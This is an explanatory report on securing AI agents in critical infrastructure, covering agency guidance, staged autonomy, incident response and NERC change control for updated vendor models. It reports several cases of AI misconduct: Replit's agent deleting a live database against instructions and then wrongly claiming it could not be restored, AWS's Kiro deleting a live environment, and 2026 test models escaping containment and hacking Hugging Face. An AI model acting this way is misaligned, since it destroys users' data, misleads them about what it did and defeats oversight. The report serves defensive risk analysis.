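In the introduction to their guidance, ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they also observe that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical capabilities. CISA (2026) also describes agents as "increasingly integrated into mission-critical environments" in its announcement of the guidance.

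The two statements are compatible, since one describes what organisations do and the other what they should do. An agent can also do low-risk work in a critical setting, such as formatting shift reports in a grid control room. But much of the guidance, including its rules for high-stakes actions, would be unnecessary if every organisation followed the advice, so the agencies seem to expect some to go further. Their conclusion is also milder than their introduction. In it, they recommend that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, assume that agents may behave unexpectedly.

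The agencies do not define "low-risk". The worst outcome that an agent's permissions allow is a better guide to its risk than the name of its task. Even an agent with a harmless-sounding task can have excessive access, as in the agencies' example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. By this test, the original purchasing agent was high-risk from its first day, even if it only ever bought stationery, while the rebuilt one may qualify as low-risk.

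Supporters of wider use stress productivity and scale. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a project page from a NIST cybersecurity centre, describes agents as a way to scale up decisions with limited human supervision. The possible uses listed by Booth and colleagues include security agents that would analyse security data and recommend or take action. Although this task is hardly low-risk, a utility with nobody on duty at 3 a.m. might reasonably prefer an agent that sometimes disconnects a healthy office computer to leaving an intruder undisturbed until morning.

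Vendors argue that better identity controls make wider use of agents safe. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* recommends giving each agent a unique identity, tied to a human owner and secure hardware, with short-lived credentials that the organisation can revoke. Entrust maintains that companies need such a system to deploy agents at scale, rather than more prototypes. Jadhav (2026) reports in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that Nvidia now offers controls on agents' identity, authority and access while they run, with optional hardware monitoring. Both companies profit when customers use more agents. Their products address privilege risks better than behaviour risks, because an agent with valid credentials can still disable security updates to maximise uptime.

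Few infrastructure operators appear to have argued publicly for giving agents more authority. The French grid operator RTE, for example, is still testing agents on grid studies. The six agencies also suggest the simpler alternative of reducing or eliminating repetitive, low-value processes before automating them.

The standards the agencies are waiting for are still unfinished. In their concept paper, Booth and colleagues propose testing existing standards, such as OAuth 2.0, which issues tokens with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running software a cryptographic identity. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). NCCoE has since published a summary of the comments and is still taking feedback. In October, the project team set out further principles in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*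 (Booth, 2026). The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST in March that the identity and access systems that agents depend on are still maturing.

Even a finished guide from this project would not cover everything a utility needs. The proposed uses are staff productivity, security and software development, with no example from OT, and the first phase excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. NIST's draft catalogue of attacks, released in November, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This can help a utility list threats, but the utility would still have to work out what each attack could do to its pumps.

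### Extending autonomy in stages

The six agencies recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages, and evaluating it continuously to decide when to expand or reduce its scope. The purchasing agent might at first only draft orders for staff to place. It could then place orders of up to $500 by itself, and later up to $5,000.

By the same rule as for air traffic agents, a record of *n* orders without a serious error is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3/*n*. If the utility places 20 orders a day, then after 300 clean orders, or 15 working days, the true rate could still be 1 percent, which is one bad order a week. With a limit of $500 an order, the expected loss would be at most $100 a day. Raising the limit to $5,000 without raising that maximum would take 3,000 clean orders, or about 150 working days.

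This calculation applies to ordinary errors that occur at a steady rate. A clean record gives little evidence about prompt injection if nobody attacked the agent during the trial, and an attacker may wait until the limit is higher. The utility therefore has to test the agent with planted malicious documents before each increase in the limit. Its staff also have to check the drafts carefully enough to find errors, because approving them automatically will give even a bad agent a clean record.

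If the agent fails after the utility expands its permissions, the utility should be able to restore the previous stage's permissions immediately. That requires keeping the old settings and enough staff to place the orders by hand. NIST, NSA and CISA add that an organisation should verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work, so the utility should find out why its controls didn't stop the failure before it lets the agent place orders again.

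## An AI coding agent and an outage at Amazon Web Services

In mid-December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed after engineers let the company's AI coding agent, Kiro, make changes to it. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) made the failure public in the Financial Times in February 2026, based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter and several Amazon employees. Amazon disputed much of the report in a reply published the next day.

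The outage affected a tool for viewing bills, so it was minor compared with a loss of power or water. It is still a useful case for operators because no attacker was involved and both the company and its employees have described what happened.

### What the accounts agree and disagree on

Kiro, which AWS launched in July 2025, writes software from specifications and can act on a user's behalf. According to Rosner-Uddin's sources, it determined that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, settings and connected services that a program runs on. Cloud engineers often rebuild one from a saved template because it can be quicker than tracing a fault, but if the service is live, customers may lose access until the rebuild is finished.

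| Point | Employees and other sources in the Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A person's error in setting access controls; AI involvement was a "coincidence" |
| Service | A system for exploring AWS costs | The same, named as AWS Cost Explorer |
| Place | No separate account | Parts of mainland China, or one of 39 AWS regions |
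| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Access | The same permissions as the engineer, with no second approval | Broader permissions than expected, though Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Effect on customers | Small but foreseeable | No customer inquiries |
| Other incidents | An earlier outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |
| Changes afterwards | No separate account | Mandatory peer review for production access, staff training and other safeguards |

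The two descriptions of the location are compatible because AWS has more than one region in mainland China. The dispute over duration is partly about wording. Geo News' *Behind Amazon's service outages* attributes the 13-hour figure to an internal Amazon assessment, and Amazon did not deny it in its public reply. Thirteen hours is about 1.7 percent of a month, and few customers would call that brief if they had relied more on the service. For comparison, a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 took many customers' apps and websites offline, including ChatGPT.

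Amazon's statements about the earlier incident are harder to reconcile. It told the Financial Times that "in both instances" the cause was user error and that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Its public reply described as "entirely false" the claim that a second event had affected AWS. Both statements could be true if the event disrupted only an internal system. But a senior AWS employee described at least two production outages (failures of systems in live use).

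Neither account explains how the deletion got past Kiro's default request for authorisation. The engineer may have approved the deletion, approved a wider set of changes in advance or switched the requests off. The senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the last two possibilities better. If the engineer saw a clear request and accepted it, the approval step needs improvement, but if no request appeared, someone has to control who can turn requests off.

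The evidence about peer review is also incomplete. Employees said that such changes would normally need a second person's approval, and Amazon said that it made peer review mandatory afterwards. This suggests that peer review had been a custom, or at least that the software did not enforce it for this engineer.

### A destructive choice and an excessive permission

Amazon described the outage as a problem of access control, not AI autonomy. The employees put more weight on what Kiro chose to do with its access. Both accounts can be right, because the outage required Kiro to choose a destructive action, have permission to carry it out and have no one there to stop it.

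For a single task, the chance of such an outage is

*d* × *a* × *m*

where *d* is the chance that the agent chooses a destructive action, *a* is the chance that its permissions then allow it, and *m* is the chance that nobody intervenes. Suppose these are 0.1 percent, 5 percent and 50 percent. An outage would then occur about once in 40,000 tasks, or once every two months at a company that gives its agents 20,000 tasks a month. Halving any one of the three would halve the number of outages.

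Reducing *a* means giving the agent a narrower role, as in the purchasing example in the previous section. A narrower role also protects against stolen credentials and human mistakes, but it cannot help when the task requires permission to delete things. Reducing *d* means changing the agent, for example by training it to prefer reversible repairs. This helps even when the agent needs broad access, but it doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave on the next task.

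Amazon argued that the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action. Any tool or person can be given excessive permissions, but the risk also depends on how often the one given them makes a destructive choice. If an engineer would delete a live environment once in 10,000 tasks and an agent once in 1,000, giving the agent the same excessive permission is ten times as likely per task to lead to a deletion. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish any error rates.

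Both sides also have reasons to favour their own explanation. Amazon sells Kiro to outside customers, and some of the employees doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work. They said the company wanted 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

An operator in the same position should restrict permissions first, because an enforced limit works whatever the agent chooses to do. Amazon describes its new safeguard as peer review "for production access", which may provide less protection than it appears to. The phrase could mean that a colleague checks each change, or only that a colleague approves the access. In the second case, an agent could still delete something during an approved session.

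### Analysing the outage with CAST

The six agencies that issued the May 2026 guidance on agents recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) for investigating incidents. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed this method. It treats an accident as a failure to control a system's behaviour, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

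In CAST, a controller is any person, organisation or program that directs something else. It sends commands, receives feedback and acts on a model of the situation, which may be wrong. Investigators first identify the loss, the hazard that led to it and the constraints that should have prevented it. They then map the controllers in a hierarchy and ask why each one's actions seemed reasonable at the time. Finally, they look for problems that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or pressure to work faster, and recommend changes.

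The loss in the AWS outage was 13 hours without Cost Explorer, according to the employees. The hazard was a live service with no working environment, and the main constraint was that nobody should remove an environment while customers depended on it. Amazon has not published its internal postmortem, so the table's assumptions are inferences from the public accounts, and its last two columns list possible gaps for investigators to check.

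| Controller | Likely assumption | Missing constraint | Missing or weak feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro | The environment could be replaced at an acceptable cost | No deletion of a live environment without specific approval | A warning that customers would lose the service during the rebuild |
| Engineer | The permissions were narrower, or Kiro would ask first | A second approval that software enforces | A preview of everything the change would remove |
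| Access-control software | A command from Kiro carried the engineer's full authority | A separate, narrower role for the agent | A report of permissions that exceeded the engineer's job |
| AWS management | Rules written for engineers would also work for agents | Limits on agents before they work on live systems | Reports of earlier incidents and of changes without review |

The rows depend on one another. Employees said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them. If the software could not distinguish Kiro's commands from the engineer's, it could not apply a stricter rule to Kiro. An error in the engineer's permissions was therefore also an error in Kiro's, and without a second reviewer, nobody else was in a position to notice it.

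The management row is the most uncertain but may be the most important. If the Amazon Q Developer incident happened as employees describe, managers had a warning before December. Employees also said the company closely tracked how many developers used AI tools. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that it similarly tracked how often agents changed live systems without review. A company that measures only adoption will notice teams that use agents too little before it notices teams that give agents too much access.

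Investigators using CAST would treat "user error" as an early finding and then try to explain the error. The engineer may have inherited the permissions from an earlier job or needed them for an urgent repair. If the engineer inherited them, retraining that person would do little, because colleagues might have inherited similar permissions.

CAST does not estimate how likely each cause was, and investigators can keep adding higher levels of management without a clear place to stop. It also cannot establish what happened without logs. If Kiro did ask for permission and the engineer accepted, two of the four rows would need rewriting.

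System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) applies the same theory before an accident happens. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure and examine each command in it. They ask whether harm could follow if a controller gives the command, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too early or continues it too long. They then work out how each case could arise and what would prevent it. For "delete the environment", analysts would identify the dangers of deleting the old environment before a replacement is ready and of stopping after the deletion but before the rebuild. One constraint covers both dangers: the old environment can be deleted only after the new one has been built and tested and customers have been moved to it. A water utility could apply the same rule to an agent that replaces a SCADA server.

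### Replit's deleted database and the test escapes of 2026

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a network for software businesses. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies, and he had told the agent to make no changes without permission. After the deletion, the agent reported that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

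The two incidents had a similar immediate cause, an agent with the power to delete something in live use. In Lemkin's case, however, a person had explicitly prohibited the change, but only in text given to the model, and no software blocked the command. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, along with a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation restricts the agent's power to change live data, and the planning mode lets users work with the agent without giving it that power.

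The most serious incidents of 2026 involved agents that reached other organisations' systems. That summer, OpenAI said that one of its models had escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported escapes, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred. This wide range suggests the companies' monitoring was too weak to count them.

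Kiro, by contrast, changed a system that its user had permission to change. A narrower role inside AWS could have prevented that outage. Preventing a case like the Hugging Face breach also requires limits on the agent's network access, because permissions on a company's own accounts cannot protect outsiders from an agent with an open route to the internet. Security experts told CyberScoop that the test environments lacked both adequate technical controls and outside monitoring tools.

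These escapes are weak evidence of how often an operator's agent would leave its assigned environment. They occurred during tests, where developers may use unreleased models or models with reduced safeguards. A utility would normally run a released model on more routine work, but its agents may stay connected to live systems for months.

### NIST's two kinds of AI incident

Incident response has traditionally focused on attackers. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour exercise in which more than 50 specialists responded to a simulated cyberattack on an AI-enabled system. The exercise did not cover an agent that causes damage without an attacker.

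At NIST's May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed separating AI cybersecurity incidents from AI-induced incidents. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone compromises an AI system, for example through prompt injection or model theft. An AI-induced incident is one where the use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm, with malfunctions including invented outputs and operational failures in critical infrastructure. Under this scheme, the AWS outage was an AI-induced incident, whether the main fault was Kiro's choice or the engineer's permissions.

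Raunak and Cihon planned to update existing practices for attacks and write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction, with a focus on national security and public safety. The existing practices are in SP 800-61, a general guide to incident response that NIST (2025) revised in April 2025. In November 2026, NIST still listed updating this guide as future work.

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are the closest thing to a procedure for malfunctioning agents. They deal with control incidents, in which an agent goes beyond its task without anyone instructing it to. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that exploits a misconfiguration introduced by human error, so Amazon's explanation, a misconfigured role, does not rule out a control incident. Whether the engineer's instructions covered the deletion matters more, but this is unclear from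 the public accounts.

### Preserving evidence and stopping the agent

NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection first and shutdown second in their section on response. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) presents them as consecutive steps. An operator with equipment at risk cannot wait for a full investigation before acting, but an abrupt shutdown may erase the agent's working text and temporary files.

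The operator can avoid most of this conflict by cutting off the agent's access before shutting it down. Staff would revoke its credentials and block its network connections, which prevents further commands. They would then copy the memory, files and logs before switching off the machine. The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure, where each task runs on a temporary machine. This makes it harder for an agent to leave anything behind for later use, but it destroys evidence unless the operator copies the machine before deleting it.

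Blocking an agent halfway through a change can itself cause harm. If someone had stopped Kiro between the deletion and the rebuild, Cost Explorer would have stayed offline until people rebuilt it. The operator therefore needs a written procedure for finishing or reversing by hand each change that an agent is allowed to make to live equipment.

Robert Saul, who runs the AWS team that helps customers respond to incidents, gave similar advice in slides for the May workshop (Saul, 2026). He recommends that organisations list the accounts and keys their software uses, map the flow of data and document how the system fails. He also recommends preparing a decision tree that shows what they can isolate without breaking production, and what harm doing nothing would cause. At a water utility, the tree might show that staff can disconnect a purchasing agent at any time, but must switch the pumps to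 a fixed timetable before disconnecting the agent that schedules them.

The October practices also call for a control policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, and for software that enforces the policy automatically. They recommend drills, criteria for scoring an incident's severity, and tests by both people and AI systems. AI systems should do this testing only where an action outside their task could not harm critical systems, so a utility would need an isolated copy of its control network.

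Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems to monitor agents. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI monitoring in their tests because there is too much data for people to read. Monitoring is easier for an operator with a few agents and a fixed list of permitted actions. A policy decision point can check every action, and an AI monitor can look for suspicious patterns among the permitted ones.

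### Restoring service and telling those affected

Restoring the service and restarting the agent are separate decisions. After an outage like the one at AWS, staff can rebuild the environment themselves and leave the agent switched off. They should test the backup directly, since Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives who have learned of the risks to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. At a small utility, the executive could be the manager responsible for the plant.

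The last three of the October practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. This would clearly help in a case like the Hugging Face breach, where the victim might notice the agent before its owner does. For a cloud outage, the provider has to contact customers itself. Amazon's statement that it received no inquiries about Cost Explorer does not establish how many customers the outage affected, because some may have assumed the fault was temporary or their own.

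Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, because the practices are voluntary and most concern what an agent's owner should do. A utility that finds an unknown agent in its network has to contain it without access to the owner's logs or shutdown controls.

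CISA's latest advice is closer to that utility's position, though it concerns attackers who use agents deliberately. An alert of 30 November warned that these tools let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but that the vulnerabilities they exploit are the same (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). CISA has found intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, and urges faster containment, tighter access controls and advance authorisation (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

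Advance authorisation would also help when an operator's own agent malfunctions. Suppose an agent takes ten actions a minute and the engineer on duty needs 20 minutes to reach a manager who can approve a shutdown. The agent could take 200 more actions in that time, but only ten if the engineer were already authorised to block it and needed a minute to do so. Mistakenly blocking an office agent might delay a few purchase orders until morning, so the operator can let any engineer on duty block it but require the manager's approval to restart it.

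## Updated AI models at electric utilities: change control under North American reliability standards

A vendor's changes can also make an AI tool less safe. Suppose a transmission utility's control room uses a tool that ranks remedies for overloaded lines. A program on the utility's computers sends grid data to a model on the vendor's servers and displays the returned ranking. The vendor then replaces the model. The installed program keeps its version number and the screen looks the same, but the tool now ranks switching first in cases where it used to rank redispatch first.

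ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, describes similar tools, which give control-room staff real-time recommendations to help them decide faster. *AI Change Management for Utilities* (September 2026), from the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, warns that a silent model update can alter a tool's behaviour without affecting the configuration record that reliability rules require, so the utility's change process may never detect it. Ampyx Cyber sells advice to utilities, but the text of the standards supports its warning.

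### Which systems the standards cover

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk power system, the high-voltage network and the larger power stations. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves the standards and six regional bodies check compliance. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover security.

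The CIP standards apply to computers whose loss, degradation or misuse could harm reliable grid operation within 15 minutes. Utilities rate these systems as high, medium or low impact, and the change-control standard, CIP-010, applies only to those rated high or medium. Georgoulis reports in *CIP Roadmap* that NERC found in January 2026 that grid operations increasingly depend on low-impact systems.

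A utility could argue that an advisory tool does not meet the 15-minute test because a person makes the decision. That argument is weaker if staff have 12 minutes to clear an overload and no longer work out remedies by hand. Either way, CIP-010 may cover the computer that runs the installed program if that computer shares a protected network with the control system, though it usually does not cover the vendor's servers.

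### What the configuration baseline records

CIP-010-4, the version in force, requires a utility to keep a baseline configuration for each covered system or group of systems. The baseline lists the operating system (with its version) or firmware, any intentionally installed commercial or open-source software (with its version), custom software, network ports that other machines can reach, and security patches.

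The utility has to authorise and document every change that departs from this list. It decides which person or group can authorise changes, since the standard does not name a job title, and an auditor looks for a change request approved by that person or group. Before the change, the utility identifies which security controls it could affect. Afterwards, the utility checks that those controls still work and updates the baseline within 30 days. For high-impact systems, it also has to test the change before putting it into service, where technically feasible.

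Auditors ask for dated baselines, change tickets, approvals and test results, which utilities normally keep for three years. Training slides from Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, show an example ticket before and after a change. They also include a reminder to check high-impact systems for baseline changes at least every 35 days and to investigate any unauthorised ones.

Whether a new model would register depends on how it arrives.

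| How the model or tool changes | Does the baseline change? |
|---|---|
| The vendor supplies a new version of the installed program with the model inside it | Yes, because the version number changes |
| The vendor replaces a model file on the utility's server but not the program | Unclear, because the file could count as software or as data |
| The vendor replaces the model on its own servers | No, unless the utility also has to change a port, patch or program |
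| Someone changes the model's instructions, alarm threshold or data source | Usually not |

The second case is uncertain because NERC's definition of a cyber asset includes the data in a device, while the baseline list covers software, ports and patches. A file of numerical weights determines what the tool recommends, so a cautious utility would record it as software. In the third case, the one in the example, CIP-010 requires no approval, no test and no new entry.

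Registering the change would not solve the whole problem either, because the checks in CIP-010 concern security controls, such as network boundaries, passwords, malware protection and logs. A model that ranks a dangerous remedy first can pass all of them, so a utility could comply fully and still learn of the new ranking only when a member of staff notices it.

Monitoring traffic inside protected networks under CIP-015-1, a newer standard, would probably not detect an updated model, because a new model that exchanges the same kind of messages with the same address would look like normal traffic. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* (2025) points out that CIP-015-1 uses "baseline" in a fundamentally different sense from CIP-010.

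In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved a revised change-control standard, CIP-010-5, along with ten other modified CIP standards. According to NERC, the revision broadens change management beyond a fixed baseline because virtual machines, which are software versions of physical computers, no longer stay on particular servers. That purpose differs from checking the advice of a vendor's model, so utilities should not expect the new version to close the gap. Compliance becomes mandatory in July 2028, which is 24 months after the order takes effect, rounded up to the start of a quarter. Utilities may adopt the standards earlier if they notify their regional body.

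### Supply-chain rules and certified staff

CIP-013 covers risks from vendors of high- and medium-impact systems. Each utility must have a plan that a senior manager or delegate approves at least every 15 months. When purchasing, the utility must address six matters: notice of security incidents the vendor identifies, a coordinated response to them, notice when a vendor's employee should lose access, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, proof that software is genuine and unaltered, and control of the vendor's remote access.

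A change in a model's behaviour is not among them. The new model in the example is genuine, has no known vulnerability and came from the vendor. CIP-013 also does not require utilities to renegotiate existing contracts, and a utility's duty to implement its plan does not cover the actual contract terms or the vendor's performance. A utility can therefore comply even if it asks for notice of model changes, the vendor refuses and it buys the tool anyway.

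The operating standards are more useful here, although they do not mention AI. NERC defines a system operator as an individual who operates the grid, or directs its operation, in real time from a control centre. Under PER-003, utilities responsible for real-time operation must staff those positions with NERC-certified people. TOP-001 requires a transmission operator, which is an organisation, to keep its area reliable through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions, which NERC defines as commands from operating personnel. A model's ranking therefore has no authority until a certified person acts on it.

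Under these definitions, a utility cannot treat an AI tool as the holder of a control-room position. The definitions do not prohibit automatic control, such as relays that trip lines or software that adjusts generators every few seconds without a spoken command.

TOP-010 comes closest to a rule about the quality of advice. Transmission operators have to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes. TOP-010 requires them to have a procedure for judging the quality of the analysis behind that assessment, showing the quality to staff and dealing with problems. If an AI model contributes to the assessment, a good procedure would cover a change of model. But if the model only ranks remedies afterwards, the utility could argue that TOP-010 does not apply.

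NERC also discussed AI in real-time operations in a 2024 white paper, which presents machine learning as support for system operators, not a replacement for them. The paper is non-binding guidance. Soo Jin Kim, NERC's vice president of engineering and standards, said when explaining the January roadmap that operations were "evolving faster than the scope and cadence of standards development", according to the American Public Power Association. Kim was referring to equipment and companies outside the stricter CIP rules, not to AI models in particular.

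### Who answers for a bad recommendation

Federal law gives NERC and FERC authority over the users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, and a software vendor is normally none of these. If an updated model recommends a harmful switching action and a certified system operator carries it out, the utility answers to the regulators for the result, regardless of its contract with the vendor.

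A wrong recommendation does not itself violate a standard. Suppose staff follow one and it pushes a line beyond a limit that protects the wider network from cascading failures. TOP-001 forbids a transmission operator to stay outside such a limit for longer than a set time of at most 30 minutes. If staff correct the mistake in ten minutes, the utility may have broken no rule. If they also trust the tool's second recommendation and take 40 minutes, the utility has probably broken one.

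FERC set the maximum civil penalty at about $1.58 million per violation per day in its January 2025 inflation adjustment. Actual penalties are usually far lower and depend on the risk, the severity and the utility's conduct. In a 2019 case, an unnamed utility agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations of the CIP standards, an average of about $79,000 each. Regulators close many minor cases without a penalty once the utility has fixed the problem.

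Penalties give utilities a reason to keep good change tickets but little reason to look for model updates that need no ticket. A utility may recover some of its losses from the vendor if the contract allows, but it cannot transfer its duties under the reliability standards by contract.

### Contract terms for model changes

The standards do not bind the vendor, so the utility has to get protections written into the contract when it signs or renews it. For the remedy-ranking tool, the terms might look like this.

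| Term | Example | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version | The vendor runs the model version that the utility approved, and every answer carries its identifier | Silent replacement |
| Notice | 60 days before a change to the model, its instructions, its data sources or its filters | No time to test |
| Overlap | Both versions stay available for six months | No old version to return to |
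| Urgent fixes | The vendor may act at once against a security flaw, but must give notice within an hour | A notice period that leaves a known hole open |
| Records | The vendor keeps each retired version for three years and helps with investigations | Nobody can reproduce a bad recommendation |
| Suppliers | The vendor gets the same commitments from any company whose model it uses | A change one step further up the chain |

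The last term matters because many vendors build their products on another company's language model. A vendor cannot promise six months of overlap if its own supplier plans to retire the model in three.

Vendors have reasonable objections to keeping a model version unchanged for each utility. Running old versions costs money, and a vendor with 80 customers does not want to maintain 20 models. Small utilities have little bargaining power, although several could negotiate together. If a vendor refuses to keep a version unchanged, the utility can still use the tool for studies or training, where staff have days to notice an odd answer.

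Version identifiers do not prove that nothing has changed. The vendor might alter the instructions around the model and forget to report it. The utility can check by sending the same 50 saved cases every morning and comparing the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes the first recommendation in 5 percent of cases, the chance that at least one of the 50 answers changes is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent

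This works best if the tool gives the same answer to the same input. If its answers vary, the utility first has to run each case several times to learn how much they normally vary.

### From notice to full use

When the vendor gives notice of a new model, an engineer records it in the change system as if it were a new program version. The utility may want to keep these records in a separate register. CIP-010 requires a utility to implement its documented process, so compliance staff may hesitate to add steps to that process beyond those the standard requires. A separate register lets engineers record model changes without making every missing entry a possible violation.

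The new model first has to pass a retained test set, which the utility keeps from one update to the next. The set could include past overloads, cases that earlier versions got wrong, and rare conditions such as an ice storm with two lines already out of service. A power-flow solver can score each answer, including whether the grid could then survive another failure. The vendor should not see the cases, because it could tune the model to pass them. The utility also has to add new cases as the grid changes, or the set will gradually stop representing the current network.

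Next, the utility runs both versions on live data but shows staff only the old version's advice. Engineers can concentrate on the cases where the versions disagree, though this misses any mistake that both make. Suppose the versions differ in 40 of 3,000 cases, and the solver finds the new one better in 25 and the old one better in 15. If the versions were equally good, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur about 15 percent of the time, so the trial has not shown that the new one is better overall. The 15 cases where the new version did worse still deserve review, because in one of them it may have recommended a remedy that would have blacked out a town.

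After the trial, one control desk might use the new model for a month, on day shifts and only for lines with spare capacity nearby. The utility decides in advance what would end the release, such as a single recommendation that the solver classifies as dangerous but the tool does not flag. The other desks adopt the model only after that month.

Rollback to the earlier model works only if that model is still running, still accepts the current data format and has recently passed the test set. The utility should practise rollback, time it and name the people on each shift who may order it. If a security flaw forces the vendor to withdraw the earlier model immediately, rollback is impossible and staff need the fallback.

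### How many tests it takes

A utility that wants evidence about the new model's error rate, beyond a comparison with the old one, needs a surprisingly large number of cases. If the model makes a dangerous error with probability *p* in each independent case, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest error rate that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

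(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

This is the source of the 3/*n* rule used earlier for air traffic and purchasing agents. To rule out an error rate above 0.1 percent, the utility needs 2,995 cases with no errors. If it allows one or two errors, it needs more cases.

| Error rate to rule out | No errors allowed | One error allowed | Two errors allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
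| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

The utility has to choose a column before it starts testing. If it plans for no errors, sees one and keeps going until the numbers look acceptable, the test no longer gives 95 percent confidence.

A strict test will also reject good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the limit, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 cases without an error. A larger test that allows a few errors is less likely to reject such models but costs more.

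The time needed to check 3,000 cases depends on how the utility finds the right answers. If an engineer needs 15 minutes to judge each case, the work takes 750 hours, or nearly 19 working weeks, and a vendor might release another model in that time. A power-flow solver could score the same cases automatically in hours. Neither method would work for the generator-failure model, because a fleet with 24 failures a year would take 125 years to produce 3,000.

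The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, and real ones rarely are. A tool that gives advice every five minutes produces 3,000 recommendations in ten and a half days, but the grid at 14:05 is nearly the same as at 14:00. If the model handles one correctly, it will probably handle the other correctly too. Statisticians estimate the effective number of independent cases as

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

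where *m* is the number of cases in each group of similar ones and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose the 3,000 cases come from 30 days with 100 cases each, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number is about 275, so a perfect score rules out only error rates above roughly 1.1 percent, eleven times the target.

Test cases also usually underrepresent the conditions that matter most. If extreme heat occurs in 1 percent of hours, a random sample of 3,000 cases contains about 30 from those hours. Even if the model handles all 30 correctly, its error rate in extreme heat, when mistakes do the most damage, could still be nearly 10 percent. Engineers can simulate thousands of hot hours, but the simulated heatwaves will resemble one another. A utility therefore learns more from separate results for heat, storms, outages and faulty data than from one overall percentage.

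A small utility cannot repeat all this for each update. It could run the full test before first use and after major changes, and rely on the retained set and the disagreements for smaller changes. Customers of the same vendor could share the cost of a test set, although each would still need cases from its own network.

### Carnegie's case for acting now

If 50 utilities use the same vendor's model, one update can change the advice in 50 control rooms on the same night. CIP-010 audits cover one utility at a time, so no auditor is responsible for that combined risk. In the Carnegie paper of 3 December, Pendleton and colleagues address this wider dependence by extending their 2024 argument about the risks of relying on a handful of very large cloud providers. They add that the dependence is mutual, because AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and those services increasingly need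 AI.

Pendleton and colleagues propose taking established practices for introducing risky technology into critical systems and applying them to AI in infrastructure. Their recommendations are for federal and state governments, companies and non-governmental bodies. Timing is central because they expect AI to gradually replace staff, leaving fewer people able to intervene or reverse a decision. They want the remedies in place before changes become too expensive. They think the current investment boom provides enough money and incentive to pay for resilience, but only for a short time.

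The argument about timing is persuasive for contracts and fallback. A utility that still employs people who can work out remedies by hand can keep them in practice, while one that lost them five years ago has to train new ones. The argument about money is weaker for small utilities, because the investment goes mostly to AI companies and data centres, and a rural cooperative that buys a tool does not share in it.

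One of the three, Bob Kolasky, has separately called for stress tests of the systems that AI depends on. In *From Code to Concrete*, he warns that a failure in one component could spread into a systemwide outage. He is also an executive at Exiger, which sells supply-chain risk services. A utility could run a small version of this test by disconnecting the tool for a shift and recording how long staff take to clear simulated overloads.

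### Binding rules or voluntary guidance

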